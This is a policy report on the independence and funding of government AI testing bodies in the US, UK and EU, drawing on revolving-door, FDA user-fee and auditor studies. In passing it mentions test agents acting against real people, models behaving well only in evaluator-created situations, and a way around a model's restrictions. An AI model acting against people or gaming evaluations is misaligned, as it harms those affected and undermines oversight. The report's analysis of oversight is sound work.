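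The argument for borrowing staff from industry is stronger for AI evaluation than for most government work. The best techniques for running agents and bypassing safeguards go out of date within months, and much of that knowledge stays inside companies. A secondee who tested models at a developer last month can bring it immediately. The government also gets someone whose usual pay it could not afford, because the secondee's shares in the lending company make up part of the difference.

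Secondees gradually lose the advantage of knowing their company's current methods. After a year away, their knowledge is about as dated as that of someone who resigned a year ago. This is a reason to keep loans to a few months, but security clearance and training can take up most of that time.

The shares also give the secondee a stake in the results. Suppose a secondee has $800,000 in unvested shares and a favorable government report raises the share price by 5%. The shares gain $40,000 in value, more than a fifth of the top salary on the general federal pay scale in 2025 ($195,200). A damaging report on a competitor could have the same effect. Even if the secondee is not tempted, the public would have reason to wonder whether the shares influenced the findings.

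A leak could be more harmful than a lenient report. Evaluators on loan from a company learn when its rivals plan to release models, what those models can do and how to defeat their safeguards. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that after the Tech Force launch, critics asked about conflicts of interest when staff return to their companies after seeing sensitive government data. Even a secondee who obeys every confidentiality rule might still remember that a rival's approach had failed. Japan's monthly visits to the company that lent the staff increase this risk, though they would matter much more at an institute that regularly tested unreleased models.

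Private tests also need protection. If a secondee helps write a test and then returns to a developer, the developer may learn how to prepare its models for that test. The public body would then have to replace the test or trust the developer not to use what the secondee knows.

Even honest secondees take their experience with them when they leave. OPM expects many Tech Force members to move to private companies after two years, although Kupor also wants some talent to stay in government. An agency that keeps filling gaps with secondees may never train the senior staff it needs to supervise them.

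Lenders can also influence what a public body studies just by choosing whom to lend. If developers lend five cyber specialists and no biologists, the body will probably become better at cyber tests, regardless of the government's priorities. Companies that nominate people for Tech Force have some of this influence. Japan's institute explicitly invites lenders to suggest work, though it decides which suggestions to accept.

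### What studies of the revolving door found

Research on the revolving door, the movement of staff between regulators and industry, gives mixed evidence on whether the prospect of a company job makes officials lenient.

The clearest evidence of leniency comes from patents. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann compared US patent examiners' decisions on applications from firms that later hired them with their decisions on other applications. The examiners granted their future employers about 13–18% more patents. They were also more generous to other firms they might have wanted to join, and the effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring.

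The patents behind this pattern later received fewer citations, which suggests that they were worse. This makes it less likely that examiners simply joined firms that submitted better applications. The link with hiring years also fits leniency better than a lasting difference in quality.

By contrast, in a study of 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, those who later joined private firms had on average pursued their cases more aggressively. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, by Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues (2015), covered 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. It measured aggressiveness by the share of losses the SEC recovered, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the SEC named the chief executive as a defendant. However, it found some signs of leniency among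 lawyers based in Washington.

In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi used public CVs to trace the careers of about 35,000 people who had worked for US bank regulators. They found more movement in both directions between regulators and banks when enforcement was intense. If banks rewarded leniency with jobs, more regulators should have left for banks when enforcement was weak. They thought the results fitted a "schooling" explanation, in which industry pays for people who understand complicated rules.

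These studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Tabakovic and Wollmann could compare an examiner's decisions on a future employer with the same examiner's decisions on other firms. The SEC study mainly compared lawyers with each other, so it could have missed a lawyer who was tough in general but went easy on one firm's clients. Ambitious lawyers may also have been tougher and more likely to leave. The banking study followed movements between sectors and could miss individual favors.

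The jobs also reward different behavior. An examiner who grants a patent helps the applicant directly, and few outsiders will notice a lenient decision. An SEC lawyer who wins a difficult case shows law firms a skill they can sell to clients. The prospect of a private-sector job can therefore encourage leniency or hard work, depending on what employers can see and want.

The prospect of a job with a developer gives AI testers mixed incentives. Getting past a developer's safeguards is a good way to impress the developer, so testers have a career reason to search hard. They have less reason to be strict when deciding how serious a finding is, whether to delay a report or how much longer to look. When testers find nothing, outsiders can rarely tell whether the model is safe or the search was poor. The US and UK bodies cannot approve or block a release, so their staff have less to offer a company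 than a patent examiner does. Staff at the EU unit have more to offer than their US and UK counterparts.

None of the three studies was about secondees, whose incentives may be worse. Secondees already have a job to return to, so they have less need to impress other employers, and upsetting the company that lent them could make their return uncomfortable. The patent study is therefore probably the better warning for borrowed staff, while the SEC study is more reassuring about permanent evaluators who might leave later. The banking study suggests a further risk that evaluators in both groups who profit from specialist knowledge will prefer tests that only specialists can understand.

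### What safeguards would cost

Recusal, which means staying out of matters that affect one's own interests, removes few testers if it covers only the models of the company that lent the secondee. If a team of 12 testers includes one secondee from each of four developers, 11 people could work on any one of those developers' models, a loss of about 8%. But frontier developers compete closely, so a secondee also has an interest in the results for rivals. If the four stay away from every frontier model, only eight testers remain. Either loss could be worse in practice, because a small team may have just one person who understands a particular weapon.

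Recusing borrowed staff only from tests of their own employer's models would also treat companies unequally. If the US center relied on Tech Force partners, employees of OpenAI and Google could test Anthropic's models, but no Anthropic employees would test theirs. Fortune (2026) reported that Kupor had promised guardrails against conflicts of interest, but rules designed for modernizing government software may not deal with this problem.

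Selling shares resolves the conflict of interest for people who have resigned. It does much less for secondees, who cannot sell unvested shares and would lose much of their reason to accept a secondment if they had to give those shares up. Even if they sold their shares, they would still have a conflict while the company employed them.

A waiting period before secondees return to their company would protect rivals' secrets better, but someone would have to pay them during it. Six months of paid leave after a two-year loan would add a quarter to the salary cost, or $97,600 at the top of the 2025 general federal scale. If the government had to match a company package of $1 million a year, the leave would cost $500,000, or 5% of the US center's $10 million budget. A cheaper rule would let secondees return immediately but bar them for several months from working on related products or preparing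 models for government tests. The government would need the company's help to enforce that rule.

Teams that mix secondees with permanent staff reduce the risk that one person's interest shapes a result. In the earlier illustration of a 40-person-week evaluation, reviewing transcripts took eight person-weeks. Having permanent staff repeat all of that review would add 20% to the evaluation's staff time, while rechecking a quarter of it would add 5%. The partial check looks worthwhile if permanent staff choose the sample. Permanent staff should also write the conclusions, while secondees build tools and explain how companies' systems work. Secondees from universities or from companies that don't build frontier models could do more of the testing, though their knowledge may be less current.

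Publishing a list of secondees would cost almost nothing, but the US government has no reliable list even for its own use. GAO found that OPM lacks data on how often agencies use the 1970 act. Naming individual testers could expose them to foreign intelligence services, but a public body could safely publish how many secondees each lender supplies, what subjects they work on, when they serve and which models they may not test. Legislators and rival companies could see, for example, whether one developer was supplying most of a government's cyber testers.

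## Independence from companies and from governments

Even if none of its testers has a conflict of interest, a public body may depend on a company for access to a model and on a politician for permission to publish the results. Independence is easier to check by asking who controls each decision: who grants access to the model, chooses the tests, sees the results first, may publish them, can dismiss the body's head, and controls its budget. Companies have the most influence over access and who sees results early, while governments have the most over publication, leadership and money.

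### What companies agree to share

The US center and the UK institute both rely on voluntary agreements to test closed models before release. The center's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI built on earlier ones, which were renegotiated to fit the commerce secretary's instructions and the AI Action Plan. NIST says one purpose of the agreements is "driving voluntary product improvements", so the developer learns what the testers found and decides what to fix.

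The public cannot easily check the agreements' terms. Transformer reported that later in May the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, the part of its website that described the agreements. A later NIST list of the center's news includes its May 1 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro but not the agreements, which were announced on May 5.

Britain's arrangements are somewhat more visible. AISI describes a research partnership with Google DeepMind that includes shared data and joint publications. It also lists memoranda of understanding between the UK government and Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere that commit each company to working with the institute. Such memoranda are not normally legally binding, so a company that stopped cooperating would probably face no penalty. They also cover wider cooperation with the government, which gives ministers other interests to protect if the institute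 finds something embarrassing.

Some secrecy applies regardless of the agreements' terms. The US Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose companies' trade secrets without legal authority. An agency can also keep commercially sensitive results confidential for up to five years under a cooperative research and development agreement, a common type of contract. The center has such a contract with OpenMined, a nonprofit, but it is unclear whether its agreements with developers are of this type. The UK institute keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies, according to The New York Times.

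Some of this secrecy is justified. No developer would lend an unreleased model to a tester who might reveal its design, and a detailed account of how to break a safeguard would help criminals until the company fixed the flaw. But neither reason requires a government to hide that a test took place, which subjects it covered, how long the testers had, or whether the company asked for changes to the report.

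The UK institute's researchers do not learn how companies train their leading models. Without knowing the training data, they cannot rule out that a model was trained on questions similar to those in the test. They also cannot easily tell whether a model's good behavior is general or comes from narrow training on the situations that evaluators usually create. Private tests can partly make up for this, but the researchers still have only the model's behavior to judge by.

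Companies also contribute to the methods. In *Advancing AI evaluation*, Microsoft describes bringing its technical expertise to evaluation work with both governments. This is useful because developers often understand their models' failures best. It becomes a problem only if developers influence which tests count, since they could favor tests their models already pass. The center's use of private benchmarks is a reasonable protection against this.

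### Who got to test Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and gave it to a limited group of organizations. The New York Times reported that by mid-May the UK institute was the only government body outside the United States to have received the model for safety testing. The EU's AI Office had therefore not received it, and its outside evaluators also struggled to get access.

The office could not yet demand access, and the UK institute has never been able to. Anthropic probably preferred the British testers because it already worked with them and could use their findings. A voluntary system rewards testers for being useful to the developer, which is good for technical quality but leaves the developer free to choose its examiner.

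The AI Act covers models that a company places on the EU market, which limits even the powers the office gained in August. A developer that shared a new model only with American partners could argue that the act did not yet apply. Mythos might have been such a case in April.

Foreign governments can interrupt access too, as the White House did to the UK institute for 17 days in September.

### The US center from April to October 2026

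In April the White House removed the center's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer attributed the decision partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic, where Burns had been a researcher. Reports differ on what happened to him next. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that officials had pushed him out. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, described a change in who would lead the center and corrected an earlier statement that Burns would leave it, so he may have stayed for a time in another role.

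The dismissed director had worked at Anthropic, which was a legitimate concern for a body that tests the company's models. The usual remedy would have been to make him sell any shares and stay out of decisions about Anthropic. That would have been awkward for a director, since Anthropic is one of the few developers that matter most. But the same rule would also have applied to people from other companies. Dismissing him after four days instead showed future directors that the White House could remove them at any time.

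At about the same time, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the center, according to an October report by The Information that Reuters relayed. They were Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

The next change came on June 2, when President Trump signed an executive order directing the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA to create a classified process for measuring what models can do in cyber attacks. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers, according to a letter from Senator Budd's office (2026). The center's parent department got only a consultative role in designing the process, as the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) pointed out.

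A week later, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the center to stop publishing its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's summary of that report, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, names Cairncross as one of those officials. Gizmodo also reported that the center would probably keep testing models for the government's own use, and that some officials thought the order gave a new group work the center was already doing.

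The administration had some reason for caution, because Mythos had raised fears about cyber attacks and biological weapons. But it could have removed dangerous details from each report instead of halting all of them. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on June 26 to ask that the center publish "to the extent possible". He objected to the secrecy, not to the involvement of intelligence agencies, since he praised the NSA's expertise and wanted it to work with the center.

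On June 12, before the new testing process could have been ready, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to order Anthropic to suspend access by any foreign national to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic took the models offline. According to the Brennan Center, another company had apparently warned the department of a way around the models' restrictions on finding software flaws.

The center's director, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on what the models could do, and his staff seem to have tested one of them a few days earlier. Transformer nevertheless attributed the outcome to a struggle between people with access to the president. They included David Sacks, who had already left his post as White House AI chief, chief of staff Susie Wiles, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Wiles and Bessent later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.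 The models returned on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

Transformer relied partly on unnamed sources, and outsiders cannot see what the center told officials in private. Still, its account fits the June order, which had given the leading role in cyber testing to other agencies. The account is evidence that the center lacked influence, but not that anyone changed the center's findings, and no such case is publicly known.

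Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce Department official said the post had been understood as interim from the beginning, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). NIST's May announcement had called him "director", but that does not disprove the official's account. There is no public evidence that he left in protest. The department expected to name a successor within weeks, but in November the center still had no permanent director, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, was filling in.

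An October plan would move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. One of the two men had helped stop the officials' reports in June.

### Did the center stop publishing?

NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) appeared on July 17, and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 with the UK institute followed six days later. NIST has also posted an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. These publications on NIST's website show that an Associated Press report, carried by ABC News in November, was too broad in saying that the center had stopped publishing its research.

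The center has also published guidance. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), released in October, sets out ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents might act outside their instructions during training or testing. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft the center released in late November, covers how to measure "uplift", or how much more a person can do with an AI system than without it. The center will accept public comments on the draft until February 22, 2027.

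All the model reports since June are about Chinese models. They include some results for American models, mainly for comparison. In the Kimi K3 assessment, for example, UK AISI and CAISI reported that the most capable American models achieved the most serious kind of software attack on an average of 20 out of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none. The text gives the American results for the group, not for each model.

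One assessment called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and found it potentially harder to hijack than other Chinese open-weight models, so the reports do not look like propaganda. But accurate reports on one country's products can still mislead if nobody is allowed to publish equivalent reports on the other country's.

It is unclear how much of this selection began in June. The only models named in NIST's list for 2025 and the first half of 2026 are DeepSeek's, and the center had never published most of its 40 or more evaluations. Company confidentiality could explain part of the pattern, because anyone may download and test an open-weight Chinese model, while access to an unreleased American one comes with conditions. But confidentiality is a poor explanation for the lack of reports on American models already on sale, which the center could test and report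 on much as it does Chinese ones. A full report on one of those American models would be the best sign that the June restriction had ended.

### Control or influence

Critics of the center's link to the White House told the Associated Press that officials might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists argued that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts should do such work. Others thought closer ties to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

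The second view deserves to be taken seriously because in June the center had relevant test results but little say, while people with the president's attention made the decision. A White House official told The Information that the October plan was a response to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. Staff who work beside Kratsios and Cairncross may be able to explain a result before a decision instead of after it. Reuters also reported that the center has a role in the administration's framework for testing models before release.

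So far, the evidence of White House control over the center is stronger than the evidence of the promised benefits. White House officials have removed a director and restricted publication. By early December, the center had no permanent director and had not received the budget increase the president requested. However, Congress is responsible for the missing money, and a plan reported in October has had little time to produce results.

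Officials might also listen closely to the center's findings in private while keeping them from the public. That would suit a government that wants good information for its own decisions, but Congress, other countries and the companies' customers would have to trust decisions they could not check.

The center's mission makes this trust harder to earn. Alongside testing, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments. It also gives the center a role in ensuring American dominance of international standards. A damaging report on an American model could help the foreign regulators whom the center is supposed to resist. The FAA had a similar combination of duties until Congress removed its mandate to promote aviation in 1996.

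### The same questions in Britain and the EU

The UK institute is also part of its government, and in some ways it is closer to the center of power than the American one. In July 2026 it moved from DSIT to the Cabinet Office. Jade Leung, now its vice-chair, advised the prime minister on AI while she was the institute's chief technology officer. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, came from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Ministers also speak for it. In April, when the institute was still part of DSIT, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told reporters how Britain would share its methods with other countries, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

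Transformer credits these links with giving the institute more influence than its American counterpart. They also create a conflict, because a person who advises a prime minister on AI policy may find it hard to publish results that make the policy look bad. There is no public case of this happening. In August the institute disclosed that its own test agents had acted against real people and organizations, which was embarrassing for both it and the government. In April it had published its findings on Mythos, an American model, within six days of the announcement.

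This record is encouraging but incomplete, because outsiders would not know about any reports that ministers or companies persuaded the institute to withhold. No statute would stop a future prime minister from imposing the kind of restriction the White House imposed in June. British civil service law gives the director some protection, since ministers normally leave the hiring and dismissal of individual officials to the head of the department. Ministers can still change the institute's name, remit or home, and since 2025 they have done all three or come close to it.

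The institute has handled at least one conflict of interest well. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. Anthropic's value later rose from about $4 billion to possibly $900 billion, so he gave up a large gain by selling.

The EU safety unit is harder to judge because it has not announced an evaluation under its new powers. Its staff work for the Commission, which both investigates and enforces. EU staff rules make it difficult to dismiss a permanent official for an unwelcome finding, but managers can transfer officials to other posts. The Commission also negotiates trade with the United States, so it might want to delay a case against an American company for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Companies can challenge the Commission's fines in EU courts, which gives evaluators a reason to document their work carefully.

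The table scores each body's independence as low, medium or high. The scores are judgements about who could decide each matter in December 2026.

| Decision | US center | UK institute | EU safety unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to closed models | Low. Developers agree voluntarily: NIST | Low. No regulatory power: The New York Times | High. The AI Office can demand access and fine for refusal: WSGR Data Advisor |
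| Choice of tests | Medium. The center chooses within a mission set from above: NIST | Medium. The institute chooses, with some joint research with developers: AISI | High. The office chooses and may appoint outside experts: Christoph |
| First sight of results | Medium. Other agencies take part and developers get information: NIST | Medium. Shared with companies and some agencies: The New York Times | Medium, untested. Results would stay within the Commission at first: AI Act |
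| Publication | Low. Officials restricted it in June: Gizmodo | Medium. Publishes often but keeps much private: AISI; The New York Times | Medium, untested. The Commission must protect trade secrets: AI Act |
| Dismissal of the head | Low. The White House removed one after four days: Transformer | Medium. Civil service law limits ministers' role: Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 | Medium. Staff rules limit dismissal but not transfer: EU Staff Regulations |
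| Budget | Low. Congress decides each year: ABC News | Medium. Ministers decide, but for several years at a time: DSIT | Low. The Commission divides posts between units: Politis |

Adding the scores together would be misleading, because the public gains little from a free choice of tests if nobody may publish the results, or from a right to publish without access to the model. The UK institute's scores are all middling except for access, where it has so far done better in practice than its legal position suggests. The EU unit could overtake it if the office uses its powers and publishes its findings.

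### An investigator that does not regulate

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which criticized both Boeing and the FAA over the 787 battery fire, has much stronger protection than any of the three AI bodies. Congress separated it from the Transportation Department in the Independent Safety Board Act of 1974 because an investigator may have to criticize the department that oversees aviation. The president appoints its five members for five-year terms with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to the same party. By law, the president may remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

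Nobody may use the board's reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, which makes companies somewhat less afraid to cooperate with its investigations. The board must send its budget request to Congress at the same time as to the White House, so lawmakers can see what it asked for before the president's staff reduce it.

In exchange, the board cannot ground an aircraft or fine its maker. It can only make recommendations, which the transportation secretary may refuse but must answer in writing. In the EU, by contrast, a finding by the AI Office can lead directly to a recall, but companies have more reason to be guarded with an investigator who can punish them.

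An AI board similar to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) could have investigated the Hugging Face break-in without OpenAI deciding which questions the board could answer. It would help less with testing before release, since the NTSB mostly begins work after something has gone wrong. A government could have one independent body both investigate incidents and test models before release, as long as another agency decided whether to restrict a model. That body would need a legal right to access unreleased models and evidence from incidents.

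The Brennan Center argued that only Congress could create and fund such an authority in the United States. The AI Security and Innovation Act would take a smaller step by writing the center into law and ordering a study of moving it out of NIST, either to another part of the Commerce Department or into its own agency within the department. Some lawmakers have also discussed moving it to the departments of energy, war or state, partly because the Commerce Department's main mission is economic growth. Moving the center to another department would change which cabinet secretary controlled it but would not by itself protect its director or its reports.

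Statutory protection has limits too. In May 2025 President Trump dismissed the NTSB's vice-chair, Alvin Brown, who then sued. Still, removing a member of a board with fixed terms takes a public legal fight, whereas removing the director of the US center took four days.

### How a small budget weakens independence

An agency's budget affects its independence even when nobody pressures it. By the earlier estimates, $10 million pays for about 13 people to build and run tests, who could supply about 570 person-weeks of work a year. Testing 12 models at 40 person-weeks each would leave only about 90 person-weeks for other work. The $27 million that the president requested might pay for 35 testers, which would leave more than 1,000. Spare weeks let a director check a developer's claim, repeat a suspicious result, or study a risk that neither the company nor the government asked about.

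A poorly funded testing center also has more to lose from a dispute with a developer. Suppose a center gets its unreleased models in equal shares from four developers, and one withdraws after a harsh report. A well-funded center could keep testing that company's public models, since it could pay for the computing and spend weeks getting past the safeguards. A center with 13 testers might have to stop testing the company's models entirely, and its managers would know this when deciding how harshly to word the report.

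Small teams are easier to disrupt, whether or not anyone intends it. A $10 million budget supports about 22 staff, so moving three senior officials to the White House would remove about one in seven. At a center with 184 people, the size IFP recommends, the same move would remove fewer than one in fifty.

The annual budget cycle also influences the center, though less openly. In 2026 the center was waiting for a budget increase that the White House had requested and only Congress could grant. Its managers had reason to avoid offending either, and this could affect what they chose to test or publish even if no official threatened the budget.

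## Fees, gifts and outside evaluators as substitutes for public money

A public body that cannot get enough money from its legislature can charge the companies it tests, accept gifts, or have outsiders do part of the work. The FDA has charged drug companies for more than 30 years, and many regulators rely on private auditors, so there is good evidence on how fees and outside checks affect an agency.

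### What drug companies pay for

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 lets the FDA charge companies that want to sell new drugs. In return, the FDA agrees to finish most reviews by a deadline, though it does not promise approval. By 2002 its goal was to review 90% of standard applications within 10 months.

The fees paid for many more staff. According to GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2002), the drug review workforce grew from about 1,300 to 2,300 between 1993 and 2001. Over the same period, the median approval time for standard drugs fell from 27 months to 14. For priority drugs, which promise a significant advance in treatment, it fell from 21 months to 6.

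More staff probably explain much of this improvement, wherever the money came from. Outsourcing-Pharma's *PDUFA ''has no impact on approval times''* (2003) describes a study led by Daniel Carpenter of Harvard, which found that average review time fell by 3.3 months for every 100 staff the FDA added, and that the effect began several years before the fees did. This rate cannot hold for very large increases, because 1,000 extra staff would have shortened reviews by 33 months, which is longer than a review took. But the finding suggests that Congress could have sped up reviews by giving the FDA more public money.

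Fees covered 7% of the FDA's drug review costs in 1993 and 77% in fiscal 2025, according to FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*. The agency can keep fee money it does not spend, and it ended that year with about $335 million available, enough for 11 weeks of work if Congress failed to pass a budget. Such a reserve would be very useful to a small testing center that has to operate under stopgap spending laws. But an agency funded by fees still depends on Congress. Lawmakers set the amount in each year's spending law, and the power to charge drug fees expires in September 2027 unless they renew it, according to FDA's *PDUFA VIII*.

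Other parts of the FDA lost staff while drug review gained staff. To stop fees from replacing public money, the law requires the FDA to spend a minimum amount of its own appropriation on drug reviews. Officials could not calculate their exact spending until the end of the year, so they usually spent more than the minimum to be safe. Congress also did not fund about $250 million in FDA pay raises between 1994 and 2001. The agency covered both costs partly by shrinking its other programmes, which lost 15% of their staff between 1992 and 2000. Those programmes included food safety, where the FDA later fell far behind on inspections. Pink Sheet's *US FDA Could Miss User Fee Spending Triggers* reports that agency employees feared similar cuts under a House spending bill for fiscal 2026.

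Paying companies also got more of the reviewers' time. When Congress renewed the fees in 1997, the FDA agreed to meet with companies within 60 to 75 days of a request, and it scheduled 1,361 such meetings in 2001. Reviewers told GAO that a meeting involving every specialty took between 125 and 545 staff hours. The higher figure is almost 14 person-weeks, about a third of the 40 assumed earlier for a whole AI evaluation. GAO found that reviewers were skipping training to meet the deadlines, and FDA officials blamed the workload for high turnover.

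The fees give drug companies a say in how their regulator works, because the FDA negotiates the terms with them every five years. Minutes from the FDA (2026) show that representatives of companies including Eli Lilly, Bayer and Vertex questioned officials about draft financial terms in April. *PDUFA VIII* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that industry representatives at an earlier meeting asked why spending on salaries had gone up in a year of staff cuts, which anyone paying the fees might reasonably ask. The FDA negotiates from a weak position because it would lose most of its money for drug reviews if the talks failed and Congress did not renew the fees.

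### Drugs approved just before a deadline

In 2008 Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported that drugs the FDA approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to cause safety problems later. The FDA replied that the study's data contained mistakes. Carpenter admitted missing four or five safety warnings, said the FDA's own records had errors too, and published new figures. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline later received the FDA's most serious warning or left the market, compared with 5% of 226 other drugs.

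These percentages represent about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. At the lower rate, the first group would have had about four, so the finding depends on roughly nine drugs. A few corrections could change it considerably.

A follow-up study by Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, found that FDA decisions pile up just before deadlines, and again linked the deadlines to safety problems. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli objected in *Time Enough for Safety* that the analysis left out obvious alternative explanations and still contained errors. With cleaned data, they found no robust or statistically significant link with safety. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so the agency's critics might discount this reply, but the objection is sensible. A drug with worrying side effects may take longer to review and reach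 the deadline for that reason.

Deadlines clearly change when reviewers decide, but the evidence that deadlines make those decisions worse is suggestive at best. Short windows are still a concern for AI testers, who have much less time than the FDA and no way to extend it. The FDA can meet its deadline by sending the company a list of problems to fix. It seems to have done so more often as its deadlines tightened, since the share of standard applications it approved in the first round fell from 54% in 1998 to 37% in 2001.

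The US center and the UK institute cannot send such a letter. Under the executive order of June 2026, participating companies make their most capable models available to the US government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). If testers need longer, the company can release the model anyway. The main danger then is that people will mistake an unfinished test for a clean result. Testers could reduce this risk cheaply by listing the tests they did not complete and continuing to test after release. They could also ask companies to agree to restart the 30 days after a major change to the model.

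### Charging AI developers

IFP thinks the US center needs $84 million a year. If six developers split that equally, each would pay $14 million, or $21 million if only four did. The leading developers could afford this, since $14 million would hire at most 14 sought-after researchers at the pay reported for them.

How a government divides the charge matters more than the total. Between 1998 and 2002 the FDA collected $57 million less than it expected because companies submitted fewer applications. It now aims to raise 80% of its fee revenue from annual charges on drugs already for sale and 20% from new applications. RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates* gives the charges for 2027 as $416,857 a year for each product and $4.6 million for a full application. The table applies three fee designs to six developers, assuming they normally release 12 frontier models a year between them.

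| Design | Charge | Revenue if only eight models appear |
|---|---|---|
| Annual fee only | $14 million per developer | $84 million |
| Fee per model only | $7 million per model | $56 million |
| The FDA's 80/20 split | $11.2 million per developer and $1.4 million per model | $78.4 million |

An annual fee looks best for AI, and developers should owe it whether or not they take part in a voluntary testing programme. A charge for each model tested would discourage them from submitting models.

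Drug companies accepted fees because they could not sell without FDA approval and every month of delay cost them money. None of the AI bodies grants approvals that a fee could speed up, so developers would gain little by paying and might well fight a fee, as food companies did. A government would probably have to impose it by law.

A fee paid by a few companies also makes the center dependent on each of them, a risk the FDA mostly avoids by charging for almost 2,800 products. If one of six equal payers went out of business or won an exemption, the center would lose a sixth of its fee income, enough to pay for about 31 of the 184 staff in IFP's plan. A fixed formula in law and a reserve would help. The safest arrangement would let developers comment on the size of the fee but not negotiate which tests the center runs or how quickly it finishes them.

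### Gifts through a foundation

The EPIC Act would create a NIST Foundation, a nonprofit that could raise private money to support NIST's work, including the US center's. IFP supports the idea and says companies, philanthropies and other partners could contribute. The foundation would pay for things a federal agency does badly or slowly, such as large fellowship programmes and partnerships with industry. Members introduced the bill in the previous Congress and again in the current one, but it has not become law.

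The center will need appropriations for its core work, as even its supporters expect. Donors can stop giving at any time, so the center could hardly rely on gifts to hire permanent staff. Large gifts would also make it dependent on donors. If the foundation matched the center's $10 million appropriation, donors would supply half its money, and managers would know which reports might upset the donors.

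AI developers count as industry, so they could donate to the body that tests their models unless the law or the foundation's own rules excluded them. Banning their gifts would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but probably also some of the largest donors. Philanthropies also have their own interests. A donor who worries mainly about biological weapons might pay for ten biology fellows when the center most needs people who can test models for cyberattack capabilities.

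Pooling the money weakens the link between a donor and a particular test. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes a common fund run by an independent nonprofit, with input from industry and civil society. The nonprofit would decide who qualified as an independent assessor, based partly on candidates' security practices and experience trying to break models. This would protect assessors from pressure by one company better than a direct gift would, but the developers could all stop paying if they disliked the fund's work.

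Gifts seem safest for training, fellowships and research tools, because a withdrawn donation would delay a project without stopping the testing of a model. Some in-kind help is hard to refuse, such as the computing that OpenAI provided for the outside study of the Hugging Face break-in.

### When the company pays its own auditor

Private auditors can add many inspectors at no cost to the government, but the companies they inspect usually hire them. In July 2011, a private auditor gave Jensen Farms, a Colorado melon grower, 96 points out of 100 and rated it "superior". Within weeks, cantaloupes from the farm had started a listeria outbreak that killed 33 people. FDA investigators then found equipment that was hard to clean and pools of water on the packing house floor.

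The farm had paid for the audit, but one failure does not prove that payment caused it, because the auditor may have been careless or badly trained. A large experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives much better evidence, because the researchers changed the auditors' incentives and measured what happened.

Gujarat requires factories with a high potential to pollute to hire a private auditor each year. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in which the researchers and the state's pollution regulator tested a different system. They randomly assigned about half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions to new rules (233 plants, according to 3ie, which helped fund the work).

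Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant could not choose a lenient one. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee that covered the cost of proper measurements. There was a 20% chance that independent technicians would visit unannounced to repeat some of the readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

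| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that falsely showed a plant within the limit | 29% | About 6% |
| Average pollution after the experiment | Comparison group | 0.21 standard deviations lower |

Under the old rules, many of the false readings were just below the legal limit, where they would attract little attention. Some auditors worked under both systems simultaneously and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from using more honest auditors. The dirtiest plants cut their pollution most. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for these plants, which presumably expected it to receive accurate reports.

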